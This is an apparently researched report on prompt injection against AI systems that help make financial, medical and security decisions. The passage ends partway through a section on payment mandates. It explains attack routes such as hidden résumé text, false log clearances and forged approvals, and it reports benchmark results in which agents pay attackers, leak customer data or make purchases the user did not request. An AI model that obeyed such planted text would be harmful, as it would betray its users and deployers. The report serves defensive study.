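# Prompt injection as a threat to AI-assisted financial, medical and security decisions

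## What prompt injection is and how it differs from other attacks

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, an AI system that reads text (and often images) and produces text or calls to other software. The attacker gets the model to read text that makes it act to the attacker's benefit and against the wishes of its user or its deployer (whoever set the system up, such as a bank or hospital). For example, a hidden line in a CV can make a recruiter's screening tool recommend the candidate. The same weakness exists wherever an organisation relies on a model's answers about material from outsiders, which now includes invoices, loan files, patients' messages and server logs.

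### One stream of text

An accounts department might use a model to check invoices. For each invoice, the software assembles one long text, called the model's context. It contains the deployer's standing instructions (compare the invoice with the purchase order, flag anything above a limit), then the employee's request, then the full text of the invoice. The model splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. It processes the invoice in the same way as the instructions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces this problem to the transformer, the design behind current language models, because its attention mechanism, through which each token draws on the others, does not distinguish instructions from untrusted data.

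Developers put special markers in the text a model reads to show where the deployer's text stops and the user's begins, and which passages came from a tool such as a web search. They also train models to rank these sources. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the intended order: the deployer's instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's over any in third-party content. But models follow this order only as a tendency learned in training, and nothing in their design enforces it.

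Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly the labels affect a model's internal activity. They put different labels on identical passages of web text and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity alone. Then they labelled real user messages as tool output and fed them to four models. The classifier scored the messages as user text at 76 to 88% and as tool text at no more than 20%, so the style of the messages had more effect than their label. These scores also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a language model that can take actions through software tools) leak a file, 2% succeeded where the planted command registered least as user text, and 70% where it registered most. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the roles better.

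### Direct and indirect injection

The name caught on in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoning a translation task because the passage for translation contained a contrary order. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and proposed calling it prompt injection, after an old attack on databases. (Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the same weakness to OpenAI that May.)

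In direct prompt injection, the simplest version, the attacker is the person typing into the system. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which that person is innocent. Applications had begun to fetch web pages and emails for the model to read, so an attacker could plant text in one of those. The paper named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on several systems, including Bing's chat assistant. The attacker needs no access to the system, only a way to write something that it will later read. A supplier can do this through an invoice, and a stranger can do it through a failed login. Direct injection still matters where the applicant or the patient types straight into the system.

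Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, distinguish indirect from direct prompt injection by who has the right to give instructions. An indirect injection comes from someone without that right, whereas a direct injection comes from a user who has it but gives an instruction that conflicts with the deployer's limits. Checking where an instruction came from can therefore stop indirect injections but will miss direct ones.

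Checking what a command asks for is a bad way to tell injected commands from legitimate ones. One researcher went through all 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites for agents, and for each could think of a routine situation in which a legitimate user would want the same thing done. For example, an attacker might change the payee of a standing payment to steal money, but a user might make the same change for ordinary reasons.

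### Neighbouring attacks

People most often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids for everyone, such as instructions for a weapon. Willison complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that people now also use his term for jailbreaking, which is harmful because developers who think prompt injection only embarrasses the vendor decide that it is the vendor's problem. The two attacks use overlapping techniques, but a jailbreak gives the user what he asked for, while an indirect injection usually harms the user.

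Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, while the model is being trained. The attacker slips examples into the training data, and every system that uses the finished model inherits the flaw. Prompt injection does not change the model. The behaviour it causes stops when the injected text is removed from the context, unless the system has saved the text to a memory that it rereads later. Greshake and colleagues point out that injection also takes less technical skill and less money than attacks like data poisoning, and almost no control over the model.

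An attacker can fool an image classifier by computing small changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that push the classifier's score from one label to another. The classifier has no instructions to override. A prompt injection is usually a plain sentence that a person could read and understand, even when it appears inside an image.

Prompt injection most closely resembles ordinary fraud. A forged bank statement misleads any person or machine that reads it by supplying false information for the task they were given, whereas an injection, on the textbook view, makes the reader perform a different task. This distinction is clear in extreme cases but fails in some of the most important ones.

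### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written web application builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname, into a line of SQL. An attacker can type characters that end the surname and begin a new command, which the database then runs. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a placeholder and supply the surname separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder only as a value.

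In 2022, Willison hoped the same fix would work for prompt injection, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for each, and that text in the data field could still take control of the model. By April 2023, he had added a note that the fix looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

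In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests prompt injection can be fixed the same way. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a programmer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, labels and special training all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection may never become as rare as SQL injection now is on websites after a decade of breaches.

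David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this account a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. This is a judgement about current models, and designers may still be able to recover some of the separation outside the model by keeping untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions.

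Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop false data from misleading a model. A database can store a surname regardless of its meaning, but a model that checks invoices has to let their contents affect its answer. Parameterised queries, which stop databases from running input as commands, don't protect against false values either.

### Four cases on the border

A supplier who delivers 80 units but bills for 100 commits fraud. The only thing wrong with the invoice is the false amount, which would mislead a clerk as easily as an AI. Suppose instead that the figures are correct, but the supplier has added a sentence in white type asking the AI to approve the invoice. The sentence's only purpose is to steer the model, and any definition of prompt injection covers it.

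The third case is a log entry. Security software records what visitors to a system do, and some of the recorded fields contain text the visitor supplied. An attacker fills one of these fields with a false note that an administrator has reviewed and cleared the activity. The fourth case is a medical query that quotes a treatment guideline that no medical body issued. Researchers have tested models on both kinds of text. Neither contains an instruction, but both are false evidence, like the inflated invoice, and are meant to steer the model's judgement, like the sentence in white type.

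Published definitions disagree on whether these two cases count as prompt injection. *On Task, Off Track* requires an instruction written by the attacker, which excludes both. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) counts an input as an instruction if it caused an action. That definition includes both cases once the system acts on them, but it also includes the inflated invoice, since the false amount causes a payment.

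The most workable test comes from *Beyond Instruction Override*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon. Under this test, a text is an injection when it attempts to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. A false claim about something its source does have authority over is misinformation. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over damaged goods and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites $1,074.99. If the agent pays the higher sum, the buyer has set an amount they had no authority to set. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false story of damage would have been misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that reason.

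By this test, the log entry is an injection because visitors cannot clear alerts. The invented guideline is also an injection if the deployer has specified which guidelines count. The inflated invoice is plain fraud if it is the only record of what the company owes. But if the deployer has told the model to pay the amount on the purchase order, the same invoice is an injection because it is an attempt to get a different amount paid.

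So the answer depends on someone having settled who decides what, and people disagree about that even in prepared material. Two annotators who checked 111 draft cases for Zhang and colleagues agreed on the authority condition in 84.7% of them, the lowest agreement for any of the three conditions. The user's request in each case was supposed to state the authority explicitly, which real requests seldom do.

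### What the blurred border does to defences

Many defences look for commands, so they can miss attacks phrased in other ways. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 90 finished cases. For each case, they wrote several attacks that aimed at the same harmful outcome by different routes, such as a bare demand, a false rule or a false claim about the situation. They then added an injection filter, a separate check that looks for signs of injection in incoming material. In this version, the filter deleted whatever it found. The attack success rates below are the shares of attacked runs in which the harmful outcome occurred, averaged over five models.

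| What the planted text is about | No defence | With the removal filter |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome to pursue | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule that governs the choice | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The actions available | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of an observed value | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state of affairs | 18.6% | 12.1% |

None of the five models is a current leader, so the differences between kinds of attack matter more than the exact success rates. The filter cut the success rate by about three quarters or more for the first four kinds, but by only about a third for false claims about the current state and about a quarter for misread values. Under this classification, the invented guideline is a false rule, which the filter handled fairly well, and the false clearance in the log is a false claim about the current state, the kind that got through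 most often.

A capable model may recognise that a claim is false and still act on it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) had twelve models judge a proposed answer and, in a separate trial, solve the same problem with that answer supplied. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when judging it adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when solving the problem. The study involved no attacker or planted instructions, and logic puzzles are very different from fraud review, so these rates will not carry over to real attacks.

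Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object to detecting injections by searching text for commands. Their example is an emailed request for a travel refund which mentions that the department head has approved it. A filter cannot tell from the wording whether the approval is real. They built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with a claim of prior authority in one version and a neutral remark in the other, and tested two of Meta's injection filters on them. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was hard for these filters because they were trained for cruder attacks, but better training would not help a filter tell a true approval from a false one in identical words.

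Deleting every such claim would not solve the problem, because some are true. The paper gives a small proof of this difficulty. Suppose two situations look the same to the agent, but the approval is genuine in one and forged in the other. The agent must act with the same probability *p* in both, so it carries out the forged request with probability *p* and blocks the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error probabilities always add up to one. Only new information can lower the total, such as a signed approval, the company's own records or an answer from the user. The proof does not establish that such pairs exist in every deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. Much of the problem disappears where the deployer can check the claims that matter.

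### Verdict attacks and action attacks

An attacker's possible gains depend on the decision pipeline, the chain from incoming material through the model's output to an approval, recommendation or action. A verdict attack changes the model's judgement, so that it rates a suspicious login as harmless or a weak loan file as sound. It works even if the model has no tools, and the resulting answer looks ordinary. An action attack makes the model misuse a tool, for example to send a payment or widen somebody's access, but this leaves an event in the records, and a rule outside the model may be able to block it.

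Corrupted verdicts and wrong actions occur together wherever software acts on verdicts. Siu and colleagues describe a help-desk agent that, while investigating a user's failed login, reads a log entry in which a forged sender vouches for the user as an administrator. The agent accepts the claim, which is a corrupted verdict, and then grants access, which is a wrong action. It also stores the false claim, so later sessions start from it. In the refund dispute, the agent uses the right tool and gets only the amount wrong. Such attacks are therefore hard to stop by limiting tool use. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded in an average of 15.4% of attacked runs with a defence of this type, compared with 17.0% with no defence.

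## Why systems that help make decisions are exposed

Organisations usually bring a language model into decision work because they have more to read than their staff can get through, and outsiders wrote much of it. Four things have to be true before an outsider can exploit this:

1. The system must read material written by the party it judges, or by others with a stake in the result.
2. That material may steer the model.
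3. The model's output changes something an attacker values.
4. Later checks do not reliably catch a changed output.

Where all four premises hold, an attacker can influence a decision they have no right to make. The attack fails or gains the attacker nothing if any one of them is false. Each premise is open to a serious objection, and the argument does not apply to some systems.

### One loan application, from intake to payout

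A fictional bakery applies to a bank for £80,000 to buy ovens. The owner fills in a form and uploads two years of accounts, bank statements, a business plan and a supplier's quote. Software extracts the text from these files, including text that a person looking at the page would not notice. Nearly all of this text comes from the owner or from people the owner deals with.

During retrieval, the software looks up a credit report, the bank's lending policy, the bakery's website, customer reviews and the bank's own notes on the customer. Outside text also enters at this step, in less obvious places. The bakery's owner writes the website, anyone can write a review, and the payment descriptions on a bank statement often come from whoever sent the money. Even the bank's notes may include an email from the owner that an employee pasted in last year and that now looks like the bank's own text.

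The model then receives all this in one context, together with the bank's instructions, so the outside text can now affect the result. The model produces a risk grade, a one-page summary and a recommendation. The summary paraphrases and sometimes quotes the owner's words, so a second model that drafts the offer letter from it will read outside text indirectly. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of financial agents, describes the same route between agents that negotiate with each other.

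The last stage is the action. A loan officer approves the loan, or software approves it because the grade is good enough, and the bank pays out. The bank also files the summary and will retrieve it for next year's review of the account.

### Text from the party being judged

Some people who expect software to judge them write for it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés held by the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text aimed at screening software. More than 90% of the hidden passages added content, such as lists of skills or invented experience, and gave no instructions. Some of the hidden text was probably meant for older programs that match keywords, since part of the collection covers six and a half years. But loan and grant applicants have the same motive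 to influence the software that assesses them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats every grant submission as text controlled by an adversary.

A bank could, however, keep the model from reading any prose. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a fairness audit of mortgage decisions, used a language model this way. The model received eight items per application, including income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio, and returned a decision with numbered reason codes. If the software accepts only numbers and fixed categories, an applicant to such a system could lie about income, which is ordinary fraud, but could not enter text for the model to read. The first premise then fails, even though a language model makes the decision.

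Conventional fraud and credit scores are the main exception to this argument. A typical card-fraud model takes numbers such as the amount, the hour and the distance from the last purchase, and combines them by a fixed formula or a set of decision trees into a probability of fraud. It cannot read prose, so an attacker cannot give it written instructions. It has other weaknesses, which *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats separately from prompt injection. In one experiment the paper describes, attackers with full knowledge of a simple fraud model calculated changes to its numerical inputs that cut the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. These attacks require different skills from prompt injection, and different defences.

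A system is exposed to prompt injection wherever a language model reads free text, images or documents. This can happen before or after a conventional model calculates a score. One language model may read an uploaded payslip and pass the income figure to the scoring model. Another may read the payment descriptions and explain the score to an investigator. A bank can therefore be exposed at both points even if nobody can manipulate its fraud-scoring model with written instructions.

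Giving up prose also means losing useful information. The bakery's one bad year may have a good explanation, such as a flooded shop, that appears only in the business plan. A bank that wants the model to consider the flood has to let it read what the owner wrote.

### How far the text can steer the model

In some settings, models are much harder to sway than people. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models decisions in finance, health care and education that followed explicit rules. In one of the nine scenarios, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 and the rule required 680. Some versions of the prompt added a vivid story of hardship, and others added a neutral passage of about the same length. The stories made almost no difference. Their effect was 0.003 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions on which 0.2 counts as small, compared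 with 0.3 to 0.8 in similar studies of people. The models mostly changed their decisions when the researchers changed a fact that mattered, for example by raising the score to 700, so they were not simply repeating one answer.

For a bank with firm rules, this is a good reason to doubt the second premise. But the stories were sincere appeals like those real applicants write. When Chun and Elkins inserted a direct order to approve, seven of the eight models followed it. Firm rules also leave little need for a model, since a line of ordinary code can compare 672 with 680.

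Text seems to influence decisions more when the evidence is balanced. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promoting text with no new qualifications to résumés. This reliably raised an applicant's rank when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used it. When the candidates differed in quality, it helped less on average, though a weaker candidate occasionally overtook a stronger one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example from lending that involved no attacker. A model approved a request for $3,064 written in flawless English and rejected one with the same finances and frequent grammatical errors. Either decision was defensible, because the borrower had a low credit score but wanted a small sum. A single pair is not enough to tell how often this happens.

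Models have become better at ignoring crude commands. But according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster wins people over with a plausible story. The second premise therefore holds more strongly the more a bank or hospital relies on the model's judgement instead of explicit rules.

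### What a changed output is worth

Security engineers often trace an attack from a source to a sink. OpenAI defines the source as a way to influence the system and the sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a stranger. This suggests an objection to the third premise, which is that if the bakery's file goes to a model that can only write a recommendation, there is no sink, and an attack can at worst produce flawed text.

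Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the nearest published relative of the four-premise argument, follows similar reasoning. Until models can reliably refuse injections, it advises, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

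A human or some other reliable check should approve the actions of an agent that needs all three properties. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every system that matters, whether private or not. Meta then changed the label on the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

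The bank's loan assistant satisfies the rule because it reads the owner's files and the bank's records but cannot send or alter anything. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover "misinformation in the agent's response", which it lists among the less serious outcomes of an injection. That ranking is reasonable for an assistant that plans holidays, but verdict attacks work through the people who act on the response. At the bank, an officer releases £80,000 because of the response, so the officer's signature is the sink.

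Limiting a model's privileges is also difficult in systems that help make decisions. David C recommends a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An email assistant can follow this by losing access to sensitive tools whenever it opens a stranger's message. But most decision systems exist both to read a party's information and to help make a decision based on it. A loan applicant has no privilege to assess a loan, so if a bank applied the principle strictly, its model could not help decide an application it had read.

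How much an attacker gains also depends on how the system's output is used. There are three kinds of system, and one bank may run all of them. An advising system prepares a recommendation for a person who decides every case. A sorting system determines which cases deserve attention, for example by ranking security alerts or fast-tracking simple loan applications. An acting system carries out its own decisions, such as paying out loans below £10,000.

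Mao and colleagues rank financial agents on four levels, from advisory agents, which leave every action to people, to fully autonomous ones, which run a portfolio without human approval of individual transactions. Sorting systems are hard to place on this scale. A system that puts an alert at the bottom of a long queue may have made the final decision about it, because nobody will read that far, even though the system moves no money and so looks about as harmless as an adviser. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed only needs the system to rank the alert that low.

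The third premise fails for many uses. Nobody gains much by corrupting a tool that helps employees find the right page of the lending policy, or one that drafts a letter after the decision, as long as the letter cannot change the terms.

### Why later checks may not catch it

Few banks would pay out £80,000 solely because a model recommended it. The amount must also fall within a limit, and an officer must sign. Some checks of this kind work even if the model has been compromised. If the bank caps a loan at a multiple of the profit in the tax authority's records, nothing written in the business plan can raise the cap. The fourth premise fails wherever a check uses evidence that the attacker could not write and is strict enough to determine the outcome.

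An officer's check is much weaker when it relies on the model's summary. People tend to trust polished text, which adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, even though the attending physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The pilot involved no attacker trying to hide the errors.

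A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the bakery's file contains four facts: sales rose 12%, the owner repaid two earlier loans on time, a café chain that buys 40% of the bread is leaving in March, and the lease ends next year. One summary opens with the growth and the repayments, then mentions upcoming changes to the customer base and premises. Another opens with the loss of the largest customer. An officer who checked either summary against the file line by line would find nothing false, but the two summaries point towards different decisions.

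*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured this effect in 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a choice and three against. Twelve model configurations wrote a neutral summary of each scenario, then another for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The models hardly ever dropped facts to suit the goal. On a scale where leaving out one unfavourable fact counts as 0.33, the average shift never exceeded about 0.03. But the models did move favourable facts forward and change the wording. A maximum cost of $8,900, for example, might become "just $8,900". A judge model scored each fact's presentation from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for it), and the average rose by 0.15 to 0.30. The goal in these tests came from the operator's own instructions. An attacker would first have to get the model to adopt a goal, but the resulting summary would then pass a check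 for missing or false facts.

Models also change the tone of what they summarise when nobody has given them a goal. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found a shift in sentiment between source and summary in 21.86% of cases. Reviewers therefore can't infer an attack from a slanted summary. Doctors had worried about slanted summaries before most hospitals had summarisation tools. Pulse+IT, a digital health news site, quotes a warning from a 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA* that summaries might emphasise whatever the clinician already suspected.

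The way an AI presents its analysis can change what trained readers decide. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI analysis and could then revise their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but 2.81% of responses went from right to wrong. Among participants who were right to begin with, 5.6% switched to a wrong answer after reading a correct analysis, compared with 10.3% after an incorrect one. One participant gave up a correct answer about a patient with earwax and good hearing because the analysis had mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss.

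Cheng and colleagues define the harm as the gap between what a perfectly rational reader would gain on average from the information in a text and what actual readers gain from it. A check for factual errors cannot detect this loss, because the information is the same in both cases. The models in the study were meant to help. An attacker who could influence the emphasis would presumably do more damage, but the experiment did not test that.

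### Finance, medicine and security compared

The four premises hold to different degrees in the three fields.

| | Who writes the text | What the attacker gains | Can the result be reversed? | Who looks next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Applicants, suppliers, senders of payments | A loan, a payment or a missed fraud warning | Sometimes, if the bank acts before the money moves on | A loan officer or payments clerk; often nobody below an automatic limit |
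| Medicine | Patients, other clinics, authors of retrieved documents | A drug, an insurance payment, sales of a product or harm to a patient | A prescription, until the patient takes it; an injury or a late diagnosis, often not | Usually a clinician |
| Security | Anyone who can cause a log entry or send an email, including the intruder | Access, or time without detection | Access, yes; stolen data, no | An analyst for high-ranked alerts; perhaps nobody for the rest |

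The premise that people gain by misleading a system that assesses them is easiest to dispute in medicine, because most patients want the right diagnosis. Exceptions include people who seek a controlled drug or a certificate for an insurer. Other people whose writing reaches the model may also gain by misleading it, and the patient never sees how their text gets there. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies imported clinical notes and external documents as possible carriers of injected prompts. It recommends that a clinician approve any referral or change to a medication list before the system carries it out.

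In security work, some of the text the system reads routinely comes from intruders, because its job is to examine what they do. A successful attack is also hard to notice, because the intruder gains most when no one responds. A bank that makes a bad loan will eventually notice the loss, but an alert wrongly closed as harmless looks the same as the many closed correctly.

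## Financial approvals and payments

Language models take part in two kinds of financial decision. In the first, an institution decides about someone else, for example whether to lend to a bakery, pay an insurance claim or report a transfer as possible money laundering. Attacks on a lender's system usually come from the person being assessed. In the second, software acts for a customer, who might ask it to buy shoes or explain last month's spending. Here the attacker is usually a seller or a stranger, and the customer is the victim.

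### How much institutions leave to language models

There seems to be no public count of how many loans, claims or money-laundering reviews language models decide in 2026. Zeng and colleagues describe AI as a primary decision engine in finance, whose outputs can approve credit or block a transaction with little opportunity for human oversight. But their survey covers all kinds of AI, including conventional scoring models. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that firms increasingly deploy agents built on language models for risk assessment and automated decisions, but that security risks still limit large-scale use. Both accounts could be true if banks mostly use language models to read and summarise files, and leave decisions to staff or older software. This is a guess, but a bank that worked this way would still be vulnerable to verdict attacks.

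Identity checks are a partial exception. Zeng and colleagues single out the deepfake, a fabricated face or voice that passes for a real customer's, as the AI attack on these checks, and they classify it separately from prompt injection. But injection becomes possible once a language model reads the identity document or the applicant's explanation of a mismatch.

### Attacks on simulated bank workflows

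Yang and colleagues built 31 simulated workflows in January 2026, including personal loan approval, insurance claims, cross-border transfers and the analysis of suspicious transactions. They added 107 vulnerabilities modelled on real regulatory cases. About 35% involved compliance violations, 28% involved fraudulent approvals, and the rest involved bypassed permissions, leaked data and actions hidden from the audit log.

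In each workflow, the agent could read and change a database, subject to permission checks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's tool calls, the resulting changes and the conversation together showed that it had broken the relevant rule. A model that replied sympathetically to a fraudster but took no action counted as having resisted the attack.

The researchers attacked every vulnerability with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks. They classify only two of the techniques, which account for 214 attacks, as prompt injection. Four more are jailbreaks, such as role play, and the last two are "financially adapted" attacks, which impersonate someone in authority or appeal to the model's sympathy. This classification is debatable, because under the authority test in *Beyond Instruction Override*, an applicant who pretends to be a supervisor to get a loan approved is also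 attempting an injection. However, the choice of classification hardly changes the results. The injection column below averages the two techniques that the researchers classify as prompt injection.

| Model | Success rate, all 856 attacks | Success rate, 214 injection attacks | Vulnerabilities opened by at least one technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 51.4% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 41.1% | 81.3% |
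| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 40.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 34.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 26.6% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 23.9% | 55.1% |
| Gemini Flash Preview | 23.6% | 22.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 18.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 5.6% | 26.2% |

None of these is among the leading models now, so the differences between them are more informative than any single figure. The success rate varied more than sevenfold depending on which model the bank used. Yang and colleagues attribute the two Claude models' low rates partly to a firmer separation between the deployer's instructions and the user's. They also noticed that in long exchanges the Claude models tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, while other models went ahead.

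The last column matters to a bank because a fraudster can try more than once. Only 6.7% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but at least one of the eight techniques worked on 26% of its vulnerabilities. If the successes had been spread at random, that figure would have been about 43% (1 − (1 − 0.067)⁸), so they were concentrated in particular vulnerabilities. A bank that tests its own workflows has a fair chance of finding and fixing these, but an attacker who finds one first has good odds of exploiting it again.

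All of these attacks arrived as requests from the user, so they are mostly direct injections. They show what might happen when an applicant chats with a lender's assistant, or a policyholder with a claims agent. They are much weaker evidence about indirect injections, such as a sentence hidden in a business plan that the model reads for a loan officer.

#### Which decisions were easiest to corrupt

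On average across the ten models, attacks succeeded most often in insurance (34%) and least often in credit (17%). Yang and colleagues suggest this is because lenders apply numerical thresholds, while insurers interpret policies, make exceptions and deal with urgent pleas, which gives attackers more ways to manipulate the model. This is consistent with Chun and Elkins's experiments, in which models followed firm rules.

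But the comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the paper's list of scenarios puts automated review of insurance claims under credit, along with the analysis of suspicious transactions. Insurance also had the highest attack success rate for only three of the ten models, although the paper claims it was the weak point for most. The three most resistant models did worst on compliance and anti-money-laundering work, where 14.1% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded, compared with 5.4% in insurance. Which of a bank's departments is most at risk therefore probably depends on how resistant its model is.

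#### What the defences caught

The success rates in the table come from agents with no added defence. The paper's abstract presents the 50% as evidence that existing defences fail, but the experiment behind it used none. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues ran three general-purpose safety classifiers over the attacks and 107 honest requests. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 61% of the attacks and 30% of the honest requests. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, flagged honest requests more often (44%) than attacks (37%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged only 12% of the honest requests, but also only 22% of the attacks.

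Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three, but it would be close to unusable for blocking loan applications. If 10,000 people applied and 1% of them attempted an attack, the classifier would flag 61 of the 100 attackers and about 2,960 of the 9,900 honest applicants, so roughly one flag in fifty would be right. It might still be useful for sending cases to a second, cheaper check.

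The experiment also does not show how many attacks would have succeeded with a classifier in place. Multiplying the two rates would not give the answer, because the attacks that the classifier misses may be more or less likely than the others to succeed against the model. More broadly, Zeng and colleagues complain that many defences in financial AI research have been validated only on simplified benchmarks and not under real operating conditions.

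### Agents that spend a customer's money

The second kind of decision starts with an honest user. To find out what attackers can do to such a user's agent, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, set up local copies of ten open-source applications and turned four automated attack tools on them. Each tool tried each scenario three times. The researchers judged success from transaction records and other evidence of what the agent had done, and ignored the tools' own reports. These are the results for scenarios in which money or goods could change hands:

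| What the attacker wanted | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| A banking assistant leaks data or pays the attacker, through direct chat | 0 of 12 |
| A banking assistant pays the attacker, through an invoice | 0 of 12 |
| A merchant's agent issues an unauthorised refund | 0 of 12 |
| A merchant's agent breaks its pricing limits | 0 of 12 |
| A trading agent sells without approval | 0 of 12 |
| A trading agent buys the asset the attacker favours | 4 of 12 |
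| A shopping agent buys something outside the requested category | 12 of 12 |
| A cryptocurrency agent pays an invalid or excessive refund | 1 of 12 |
| A cryptocurrency agent pays an unvetted address | 1 of 12 |
| A cryptocurrency agent gives tokens to someone ineligible | 5 of 12 |

The attackers mostly failed to make an agent do something outside its task, such as issue a refund nobody had requested. They did much better when the agent was already going to buy something and they only had to change what it bought. The cryptocurrency agent is the exception, and shows that attackers can also misdirect payments outright.

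The zeros for the banking assistant are encouraging but weak evidence of security. With no successful attacks in 24 independent runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 12%. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, so one might expect a newer one to do at least as well. But the attack tools tried each indirect injection only once, and Zhou and colleagues, who designed the benchmark to grade the tools, warn that a failed attack does not show the application to be secure.

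Shopping agents also did badly in a larger test. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a working replica of an online shop. The attacker could write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as a review, a rating or a product description. Indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. The effect of the model depended on the agent software around it.

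Attacks aimed at the customer succeeded in about half of the runs, but it is more worrying that they usually left the requested task intact. The agent might order the right kettle but also reveal the customer's address or change another order. Wang and colleagues call this "stealthy parasitism" and point out that checking whether the agent completed its task would not detect it.

Some victims never used the agent. Attacks that harmed other sellers, for instance by distorting reviews or cancelling orders, were the most likely to succeed. If a planted review moves a sale from one kettle to another of similar quality, the customer loses little and has no reason to complain, but the rival seller loses the sale and will probably never learn why.

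### What a signed authorisation proves

Payment companies have tried to make agents' purchases safer with cryptography. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, requires three signed documents called mandates. The intent mandate records what the customer wants. The cart mandate fixes the items, price and delivery details, and the payment mandate authorises the merchant to take the money. When the customer is present during the purchase, they approve and sign at each stage.

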